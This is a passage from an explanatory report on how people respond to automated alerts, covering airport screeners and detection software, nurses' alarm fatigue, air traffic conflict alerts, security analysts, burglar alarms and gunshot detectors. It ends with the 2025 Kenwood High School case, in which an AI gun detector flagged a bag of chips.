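In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested miscues with screeners from one international airport. They recruited 112 screeners and analysed results from 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who did not finish. Each screener judged 534 images, which included 64 complete bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. Screeners had to click on a threat to report it.

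The software looked only for explosives. In every group it correctly flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and also raised 32 wrong alerts, so 60% of its alerts were true. The groups differed in where the wrong alerts appeared:

| Group | Wrong alerts on harmless bags | Wrong alerts on bags with a gun | Wrong alerts on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
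| Both kinds | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners who received miscues missed knives about 8 percentage points more often than those who received only ordinary false alarms. Guns are easier to recognise, and the miscue group found them about as well as the false-alarm group, but the group that received both kinds of error did worse on guns than the false-alarm group.

The effect on knives in bags with a miscue may have been larger than 8 points. Only half of the bags with knives in the miscue group had a wrong mark, so if the marks affected only those bags, the loss on them was about 16 points. The group with both kinds of error had half as many miscues but missed about as many knives, so by the same reasoning its loss per miscue would have been twice as large. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a mixture of errors is harder to adapt to. In the miscue group, a wrong mark always meant a weapon was somewhere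 else in the bag, and screeners may have learned to keep looking. Chance could also explain the pattern, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable for either guns or knives.

Miscues should be much rarer at a real checkpoint. If false alerts are as likely on bags with knives as on other bags, a detector with this experiment's false-alarm rate of 7% would put a wrong mark on about 7% of knife images, compared with 50% in the miscue group. With a 16-point loss on those images, screeners would miss about one extra knife in every hundred, or about three if the false-alarm rate were 20%. The researchers expect each miscue to have a larger effect at real checkpoints, because people miss more when threats are rare.

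Screeners may have missed the knives because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the marked object. Response times did not differ between the groups, so there was no sign that these screeners finished sooner. But they could have spent more time on the wrong mark and less on the rest of the bag, leaving the total unchanged. The researchers recommend eye tracking to test this.

The bomb results were much better than those in the laptop experiment. Screeners in all three groups caught 90–93% of complete bombs, although the software flagged only 75%, so they found most of the bombs it missed. They also recognised most of the wrong marks, and the share of harmless bags they sent for a search was no larger than the share the software flagged. The miscues did not noticeably change how screeners treated correct alerts or how much they said they trusted the software. Their trust ratings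 averaged about 3 on a scale of 1 to 7.

This failure differed from the cry-wolf effect. The screeners could correctly dismiss the alert and still clear a bag with a knife in it. Teaching them to recognise false alerts faster might not help unless it also taught them to search the rest of the image.

### Would screeners miss rare threats without a machine?

People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, even if no machine has ever given them a false alert. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment with realistic baggage images, the share of weapons missed rose from 20% when half of the bags contained one to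 46% when 2% did.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that training does not stop screeners from missing rare targets.

The prevalence effect comes mainly from a change in how much evidence people want before they report a threat. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably, and the results for professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

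The true average may be lower, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results. The shift was also greater in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. Screeners at many real checkpoints get little immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think such experiments may overstate the effect in practice.

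The prevalence effect probably contributed to the dismissed alerts in the airport experiments. Screeners who rarely see a bomb may want strong evidence before reporting one, with or without a red frame. But the effect can't easily explain why compliance differed between the three simulated detectors, because their PPVs fit roughly the same base rate of explosives in each group.

The cry-wolf effect and the prevalence effect are nevertheless closely related, because the PPV is the prevalence of bombs among flagged bags. In the laptop experiment, bombs were in 4% of all images but 26% of the flagged ones. A frame should therefore make a screener more willing to report a bomb, but less so when more of the alerts are false. Some of the cry-wolf effect may be the prevalence effect occurring among flagged bags.

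Better software can reduce false alerts, but real bombs would still be rare. Even with a detector that never gave a false alert, screeners could overlook rare guns and knives that the software was not designed to find. Threat image projection addresses this problem by making threats appear more often.

### What can't a simulated checkpoint show?

These experiments used trained screeners and realistic images, so they were much closer to airport work than the student experiments in the previous section. But threats were still unrealistically common. Explosives appeared in about 9% of images in the three-detector experiment, 4% in the laptop experiment and 12% in the miscue experiment, compared with 1–2% at real checkpoints.

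Lower prevalence would probably make screeners dismiss more true alerts, because they would be more reluctant to report any threat and a smaller share of alerts would be true. With explosives in 1% of images, about 4% of the low-threshold scanner's alerts would be true, compared with 30% in the experiment. No experiment described here tested screeners with alerts that unreliable. If the software also failed to put frames around the fake bombs that airports insert, screeners would almost never see a true alert outside undercover tests.

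Screeners might also be more careful at a real airport than in a simulation, because they know that a missed bomb could kill people. But no passengers were waiting in the test room. A screener with a long queue may be quicker to dismiss an alert, especially if a supervisor complains about needless searches.

The screeners in the laptop and miscue experiments also knew an unusual amount about the software, because the researchers told them its hit rate and false-alarm rate and gave them practice with feedback. Screeners at work may have to judge a detector from months of alerts, nearly all of them false. The test sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, including instructions and breaks, so they could not show whether screeners' responses to the software get worse over years.

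All the experiments on alerts in baggage images described here also come from closely connected researchers. Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is an author of every one. It is useful that the experiments agree that screeners dismiss true alerts, but the result would be more secure if an unconnected group found the same at other airports.

Airports could measure how often screeners dismiss correct alerts by recording whether the software flagged each fake bomb and whether the screener then dismissed the alert. They would need to count dismissed alerts separately from fake bombs that the software missed, because a single count of all the fakes that screeners missed would mix up the cry-wolf effect, the prevalence effect and the difficulty of recognising explosives.

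### How do newer scanners change the problem?

Newer scanners should reduce false alarms considerably. In 2021, CASRA reported that some multi-view X-ray machines with updated software already had hit rates above 80% and false-alarm rates below 10%. Airports and manufacturers expected computed tomography (CT) scanners, which are increasingly used for cabin bags, to bring the false-alarm rate below 5%. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues still wrote that CT scanners could soon achieve this.

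A scanner with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would be clearly better than the low-threshold scanner. At a base rate of 1%, about 14% of its alerts would be true, compared with 4%, and screeners would see only a quarter as many false alerts. It would also be more practical to search every flagged bag again, a remedy discussed in a later section.

Most alerts would still be false. At that base rate, half of them would be true only if the scanner flagged no more than about 0.8% of harmless bags. The three-detector experiment suggests that screeners respond to the share of alerts that are true, so even if a CT scanner were much more accurate than the machine it replaced, screeners could still dismiss many of its true alerts.

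## Do monitors in other jobs ignore alerts in practice?

Monitors in other jobs leave many alerts unanswered, often because they can tell the alerts are harmless. US air traffic controllers did not respond to many conflict alerts, but researchers found no sign that they ignored the true ones. Nurses at a children's hospital were slower to answer alarms from patients who had recently had many needless ones, though the nurses' workload may explain some of the delay. In the clearest case of ignoring alerts, some police forces have deliberately stopped sending officers to burglar alarms that nobody has verified.

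### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers use radar displays to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. If software predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close, it shows a conflict alert on the display. The alert is a backup, because controllers are supposed to notice and prevent conflicts themselves.

Investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some mid-air collisions, so Wickens and colleagues looked for it at US centres that control aircraft between airports. They used radar records to work out whether each of 495 alerts was true and whether an aircraft had then changed course. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% between centres.

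Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response. As with the airport screeners' compliance, this would happen even if controllers judged every alert perfectly. There was no evidence that controllers at those centres ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on almost the same number of alerts, also reports that aircraft came too close no more often where more alerts were false.

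Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They did less well with conflicts that were hard to picture from the aircraft's paths. In those cases, like the railway station guard described earlier, they relied more on the absence of an alert as a sign of safety and acted less on the alerts they received.

A comparison of five centres can detect only a fairly large effect, and the centres may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were. Even at the worst centre, 42% of alerts were true, a far higher share than a guard gets from a weapon detector.

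#### Why did so many alerts get no response?

Radar records can miss a response if the controller only speaks to the pilot, so *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings. The study was for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. When controllers responded, they warned over 90% of the aircraft about nearby traffic, but told only about a third to change height, speed or course.

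Air traffic controllers made no response to 62% of alerts about aircraft flying between airports and 44% of alerts about aircraft near airports. Many of these alerts needed no response. About half the aircraft in the alerts between airports were on special flights, such as military training, whose pilots had often agreed their paths with controllers in advance. Almost a third of the alerts between airports lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for an instruction to take effect.

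Controllers responded before the alert for 67% of the aircraft that got a response. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted those alerts as unnecessary too, because the controller already knew about the problem. Between airports, 62% of alerts got no response, and adding two thirds of the other 38% makes about 87% unnecessary. The same calculation gives 81% near airports. These figures are much higher than Wickens and colleagues' 45%, partly because they include correct alerts that came too late to be useful.

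Controllers who first responded after an alert took a median of 78 seconds to give a traffic warning and 88 seconds to give the pilot an instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues think the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed before disturbing a flight. Slow responses are therefore weak evidence of the cry-wolf effect unless the situation was urgent.

Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing unnecessary alerts a top priority, because studies in other fields had found that people respond poorly to real alerts after many needless ones. But Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert software substantially. The two teams may have studied some of the same alerts, since both used data from five centres and Wickens commented on the FAA analysis.

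Neither team could say much about the most dangerous case, a real conflict that the controller has not noticed. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the FAA study's larger sample ended in an official error, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as about one in 500. Several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly had prompted the study.

*ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the FAA, attributes Wickens and colleagues' result to controllers' professionalism and constant involvement in their work. Rice co-wrote the original study, so this is not an independent view. The review also mentions that some people have turned off unreliable alarms, including in US air traffic control. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, a gas alarm had been disabled for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would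 not wake the crew.

#### Almost every alert false

Controllers in West Africa had far less reliable alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li) examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts from one system between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers judged 313 of them (99.4%) to be false. The paper misprints this percentage as 99.99%.

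Most of the false alerts had an obvious cause. The system combined radar with position signals from the aircraft, and when these did not match, it showed one aircraft as two. In 229 cases, it then warned that an aircraft was about to collide with its own duplicate. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. Controllers caused some of the rest by closing an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, knowing that this could set off an alert.

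Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they just silenced the alerts because there were so many.

The seven controllers who said they silenced alerts are the best sign of a cry-wolf effect in this group, although the survey didn't check what they actually did. The system averaged only about one such alert a day, so controllers who complained about the number of alerts may have been bothered more by how many were false. No incident followed, perhaps because controllers had other, more accurate alerts that warned of conflicts earlier. There were only two true alerts in 11 months, too few to measure how often controllers missed them.

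### Hospital nurses

Hospital monitoring equipment tracks measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one leaves its set range. Hospital staff call the cry-wolf effect "alarm fatigue", though they often also use the term for tiredness and stress from the noise.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the patient, the monitor and anyone who came in or looked through a window. Reviewers then decided whether each of about 5,000 alarms was valid (correct about the patient's condition) and actionable (it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have).

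In intensive care, 76% of alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. Heart-rate alarms in intensive care were 95% valid and 1% actionable, so a more accurate sensor would have barely changed how many were actionable. The litter alerts at Willesden Green station had the same problem.

The researchers then looked at 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no nurse or doctor was in the room. They compared the time until the nurse came to look with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

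| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses' response times were longer across the whole range after more needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses became much slower. In a statistical model, response times rose with the number of needless alarms in both places, though the difference between the groups with middle and highest numbers of needless alarms was not reliable.

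These results fit the cry-wolf effect but don't prove it. Patients who set off many alarms may also be more ill, or need more care, and so keep their nurses busier. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or illness. Nurses may also have learned about a particular patient rather than about alarms in general. If a baby's kicking has set off the oxygen alarm 40 times that afternoon, the nurse has good reason to expect kicking to cause the next one too.

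The nurses also had little information about an alarm when they were outside the room. For most alarms about a patient's condition, the message to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to go and look to find out what was wrong.

#### Can nurses tell which alarms matter?

A larger study at the same hospital filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, about one in 235, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital took this as a sign that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important.

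If so, the long delays for other alarms were mostly harmless, and perhaps a good use of the nurses' time. But the average for actionable alarms comes from at most 50 cases, and a few of those responses could still have been slow.

Several other findings fit more than one explanation. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, perhaps because they had heard fewer false alarms or because they were less confident about ignoring an alarm. Nurses also became slower with each hour of a shift, which could be due to tiredness or to false alarms. They responded faster when they had only one patient. They were slower when a family member was at the bedside, perhaps because a parent would call for help, making it safer for the nurse to wait.

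Emergency department staff also seem to keep responding to the most serious alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. At the two busier hospitals, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode.

Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and half of the less severe ones within 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, the median confirmation time rose by less than one second for the most severe alarms but by about 21 seconds for the less severe ones. The monitors therefore helped staff choose which alarms could wait.

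Johansson and colleagues could not tell true alarms from false ones. Confirming an alarm only requires pressing a button on the monitor, so someone could silence it quickly without examining the patient. In interviews, one nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf, and some staff thought frequent alarms delayed responses. Others believed their colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms.

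Some hospitals have staff who watch many patients' heart rhythms from another room, a job much like watching camera feeds. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites research in which people responsible for more than 40 patients were significantly slower to identify serious heart-rhythm problems. A guard with forty feeds could also be slow because there is too much to watch, even if few alerts are false.

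### Computer security analysts

Companies use intrusion detection systems to look for signs of attack in network traffic and login records. Analysts then decide which alerts to investigate. At the University of North Carolina Wilmington, the monitoring system raised about 100 alarms a day and marked about 10,000 events as notable, but only two to four a day were real security incidents. These figures come from *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), a master's thesis by an analyst there.

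Analysts commonly describe nearly all their alerts as false. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about the quality of their alarms. Many of the alarms that analysts described as false were what the paper calls benign triggers, which are correct detections of legitimate behaviour, like the operational false positives in the French camera trial. An employee who logs in from abroad while on holiday could set one off.

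An analyst who knows the organisation can often quickly dismiss an alert triggered by legitimate behaviour, but an attacker may imitate that behaviour. The interviews show how analysts think about false alarms, but did not measure how many real attacks they dismissed.

Roden tried to measure this in an experiment. Participants judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where the same user seems to log in from two cities in too short a time to travel between them. For each alert, they saw details such as the number of failed logins and the chance that the user had disguised their location with a private network, then decided whether to pass it to a senior analyst. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 96% for the other.

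| Result (average for each group) | 50% of alerts false | 96% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts passed on | 84% | 98% |
| False alerts dismissed | 68% | 74% |
| Share of passed-on alerts that were true | 75% | 17% |
| Time to finish | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |

The group with 96% false alerts was better at finding attacks than the other group. Roden suggests that participants who saw mostly harmless events learned what normal activity looked like, so the real attacks stood out. But this group had only two true alerts to find, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious. The other group had to recognise 25, many of which may have been harder.

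The drop from 75% to 17% does not show that participants became less careful either. If the second group had judged each alert exactly as well as the first, they would have passed on about 1.7 true alerts and 15 false ones. About 10% of the alerts they passed on would then have been true, slightly below the actual 17%.

The extra five minutes are also hard to interpret. Roden accidentally put a whole class of 20 students in the group with fewer false alerts. Most of the volunteers from outside the classes, who generally took longer, ended up in the other group.

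The experiment therefore gives no good evidence for or against a cry-wolf effect among analysts. Most of the 51 participants whose results Roden analysed were novices, and only two had worked in computer security. They had to decide on every alert, whereas a busy analyst can leave some unopened. Like the earlier laboratory experiments, this one was too short to reproduce months of false alerts.

### Police and unverified alarms

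An organisation can decide to discount alerts even if its staff would have answered them. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for US police, estimated that 94% to 98% of burglar-alarm calls were false. If 96% are false, officers make 24 wasted trips for every real break-in, and the burglar may have left before they arrive.

In December 2000, Salt Lake City's police stopped answering burglar alarms unless someone, usually a private guard, had checked the building and found signs of a crime. Police still responded to panic and robbery alarms. The number of alarm calls officers had to attend fell by about 90%.

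This policy differs from the cry-wolf effect because the police openly decided which alarms to answer and arranged for someone else to check the rest. It also made customers pay for the first check, which gave them a reason to reduce false alarms. Previously, alarm companies and their customers could install sensitive detectors while the police paid for most of the needless visits.

Schools that pay a company to review possible guns on camera have a similar arrangement, but a reviewer can look at a picture in seconds, while a private guard may take a long time to reach a building. That delay may be acceptable for a burglary in an empty shop but not for a gun in a school.

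#### Gunshot detectors

Acoustic gunshot detectors use microphones around a city to find sounds that may be gunfire. In the ShotSpotter system, software classifies the sound, then a reviewer at the company listens to it before alerting the police. Here "confirmed" can mean either that the reviewer thought the sound was a gunshot or that police found evidence of a shooting at the scene.

Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed 50,176 alerts that the company had classed as probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime in about 9% of them. New York City's Comptroller found a similar result in a 2024 audit. Of 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and could not confirm or rule out the other 771.

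Some of those 771 alerts may have been correct. Someone could have fired a gun and left before the police arrived, without hitting anyone or leaving a cartridge case. But to the officers, a real shot that leaves no evidence feels much like a false alarm, because both end in a search that finds nothing.

Neither review tested whether officers searched less carefully after many such visits. The Chicago report did find that some officers gave alerts too much weight, using the frequency of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. An officer could expect to find nothing after any one alert and still treat a neighbourhood as dangerous because it had so many alerts.

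### Which conditions resemble surveillance?

These jobs differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can suggest why people respond differently but can't prove it. Camera surveillance resembles each of them in some respects:

| Setting | How does the person check an alert? | Does the person already know the situation? | What does a response cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Looks at the radar display | Usually | Seconds for a radio warning, more for a change of course |
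| Hospital ward | Goes to the patient's room | Partly, from caring for the patient | Minutes away from other patients |
| Computer security | Examines login and network records | Sometimes | An investigation, and perhaps a blocked account |
| Burglar alarms | Travels to the building | Rarely | A police visit |
| Camera surveillance | Looks at a picture | Rarely, if there are many feeds | Seconds for a look, far more for a search or evacuation |

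The reassuring results from US air traffic control probably apply least well to AI surveillance. Controllers can safely ignore many alerts because they follow the same aircraft continuously and often act before an alert. A guard responsible for forty feeds, however, usually learns of a possible gun from the alert itself. Surveillance staff are more like controllers when they already know who is present, as the night supervisors at Willesden Green did.

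Guards can check an alarm faster than nurses and police officers can. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people who could check an alarm usually did so unless they were busy. But a guard looking at a blurred object in someone's hand may not be able to tell what it is without stopping the person, whereas a nurse at the bedside can examine the patient.

How a guard interprets an unclear picture may therefore depend on how drastic the next step is. An unsure controller can warn a pilot by radio with little disruption, but a guard may have to choose between doing nothing and calling armed police. Without a smaller step, such as asking a colleague to look more closely, the guard has more reason to decide that the object is probably a phone.

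False alerts may damage trust less when people can easily explain them. Some West African controllers knew why their system raised false alerts, and most said they still analysed each one. But a familiar explanation can also lead people to dismiss a real threat. A guard who knows that the software confuses umbrellas with rifles may assume that a rifle is another umbrella. None of these field studies compared understandable false alerts with puzzling ones, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

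Surveillance staff also get much less practice with real threats. In the larger hospital study, an actionable alarm occurred about once every 11 hours of filming, so nurses were regularly reminded that some alarms matter and could learn what those alarms were like. A school guard may never see a true alert about a gun, so nurses' apparent skill at picking out the important alarms is a poor guide to how well that guard would do.

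## When do people trust the machine too much?

People tend to check a machine too little when it performs consistently and they have other work to do. They may also act on a false alert even when they don't trust the machine much, because the threat would be terrible if real and they expect someone else to check. At Kenwood High School in Maryland in October 2025, armed police confronted four students over a bag of chips 17 minutes after safety staff had cancelled the alert.

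### What did the complacency experiments find?

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment in detail.

In that experiment, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand. Meanwhile, an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected most faults. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key.

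Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the system missed the same number in every block, either two or seven. For the others, it alternated between missing two and missing seven. Both groups had to catch an average of about 4.5 faults per block, so the number of failures can't explain a difference between them.

The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes. In every later block, participants with the consistent system caught significantly fewer of the faults their system missed. Participants with the changeable system caught over 80% of these faults after the fourth block, while the other group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automatic system off. Participants used to the consistent system then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

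The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that routine and repetition strengthen the attitude. A system that kept changing would give people less chance to form a fixed attitude.

The effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the participants' only task, and they noticed failures very efficiently however consistent the system was. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. On this account, complacency depends mainly on where people look, and a guard who has to write the shift log is more at risk than one who only watches the screens.

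It is unclear from the 1992 report whether the participants did anything wrong. The researchers had told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, although they also had to supervise the gauges, so they were partly following instructions when they neglected the gauges. But if participants with the consistent system had sensibly saved their attention for the other tasks, they should have done those tasks better, and they did not reliably do so.

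Whether the consistent system missed two faults per block or seven also made no reliable difference. Someone weighing the effort of monitoring against its benefits would watch a system more closely if it failed more often. But the experiment had only about six people at each level, so it could easily have missed such a difference.

Even the better system missed one fault in eight, so participants got a reminder every five minutes that it could fail. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could still do harm if a system caught 99% of faults or more. A guard's software may go for years without a known miss, and the experiments offer little evidence about how watchful people would be after that long.

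### Can people depend on a machine they distrust?

People can rely on a machine's advice without feeling content with it, so the word "complacency" can mislead. Alberdi and colleagues studied specialists who read breast X-rays with software that marks possible cancers. With the software, the specialists made fewer mistakes on some cases and more on others, and some of the extra mistakes came from specialists who said they distrusted it.

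One way this could happen is that the reader starts to want more evidence before acting. Working alone, a cautious reader might send a patient for further tests because of a slightly suspicious patch. With software, the same reader may wait to see whether it marks the patch, and send the patient home if it doesn't. Searching more carefully would not help, because the reader has already looked at the whole X-ray and found the patch. A guard who sees an odd bulge under a coat could make the same mistake by waiting for the weapon detector to react.

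Alberdi and colleagues also describe experiments by Linda Skitka and others in which people monitored simulated aircraft instruments. The experimenters told participants that an automatic aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it, and people with the aid made more errors than people without it.

People who trust a machine can make mistakes when its advice is wrong or missing. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The alert at Kenwood is an example of the first and the lack of an alert before a shooting in Nashville, described below, is an example of the second, though neither case fits the laboratory pattern neatly.

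### How did a cancelled alert bring armed police to Kenwood?

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. Allen had a bag of Doritos, and Omnilert's software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. The company's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it.

The table follows the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit.

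| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

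Officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon.

The people responsible for judging the alert did so correctly within two minutes. Principals and others receive the same notifications as the safety staff, but only "for awareness purposes". The principal was therefore not supposed to decide anything, but had a picture of what might be a gun and could contact a police officer directly.

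#### What did the inspector general find?

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff, and hearing from police that the grounds were clear.

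The principal looked closely at the picture, as a careful person should with a doubtful alert, and so was not complacent in the usual sense. But focusing on the picture may have kept the principal from noticing that three people had already settled the question.

The inspector general could not verify the district's claim that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, because the district could not produce attendance records. Investigators found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had received no individual training. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal had received no training on Omnilert.

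Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If the three who cancelled it were among them, 12 others received an alarming picture but took no part in the decision to cancel. If each of those 12 had a 1% chance of missing the cancellation and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 11%. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and train senior staff and police twice a year.

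The report also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Cancelling an alert inside the school system therefore does not guarantee that police will stop acting on it.

Investigators found no evidence of racial bias in the software. They concluded that it had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand as well as to a blue bag. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. He has also asked whether the principal would have contacted police about white students, which investigators can't determine by examining the software.

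#### What does the lawsuit allege?

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers on November 17, 2026. No court has ruled on their allegations, which go beyond the inspector general's findings in several ways.

The complaint alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that the object was a gun, according to Matthews. Such a score may only measure how closely an object resembles the guns in the software's training pictures. If it were the chance of a real gun, nine in ten such alerts would involve one, yet fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the district's schools required notifying the police. Anyone who reads the score as that chance will trust the alert far too much.

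The sources also differ on what the principal knew. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the lawsuit alleges the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that the principal had not noticed it. Overriding it would be a clear case of automation bias, because the principal would have trusted the machine over three colleagues who had checked its alert. If the principal never saw the cancellation, they were acting on old information. The inspector general's account has more support so far, because it comes from an investigation, while the allegation comes from one side of a lawsuit.

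The principal may not have believed the alert even then. UA.News reports that the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes texts quoted in the complaint, in which the school resource officer later told the principal it was a bag of chips and the principal replied with laughter and "thanks for checking". The texts are upsetting beside the students' account of fearing for their lives, and they suggest that the principal saw the message as a request for a check. By the time officers arrived, the doubt had gone and they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

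WMAR-2 News reports that the lawsuit also accuses the officers at the scene of drawing their guns without first looking at the picture of Allen, although they had it. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, one officer told the students after the search that "AI is not the best", and another swore about Omnilert. If so, some officers had a low opinion of the system whose alert had brought them there, though they may have formed it only when they found the chips.

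In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Len Kamdang, a lawyer for the students, told Kelleher that the case is about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment." That describes the officers if they had the picture and did not look at it, but it describes the safety staff poorly, since they overruled the machine almost at once.

#### How did the company and the district reply?

In October 2025, Omnilert told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that the image closely resembled a gun and that the system had "operated as designed". The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the program had done its job, which was to raise an alert for people to check.

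After the students sued, Omnilert apologised for what they had gone through and said it should not have happened. The company defended sending anything that could be a gun to trained reviewers, saying that missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" and that it would respond to the complaint in court.

The district declined to comment on the lawsuit to WMAR-2 News but told TMZ that it uses Omnilert in all its schools as one of its safety measures (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). It had earlier accepted the inspector general's recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. The police department told The Baltimore Banner after the incident that officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information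 they had.

That defence is partly reasonable, because officers who hear of a person with a weapon must prepare for one. But it depends on the information they were given, which by then lacked the most important piece, the cancellation.

### What happens when a reviewer approves a false alert?

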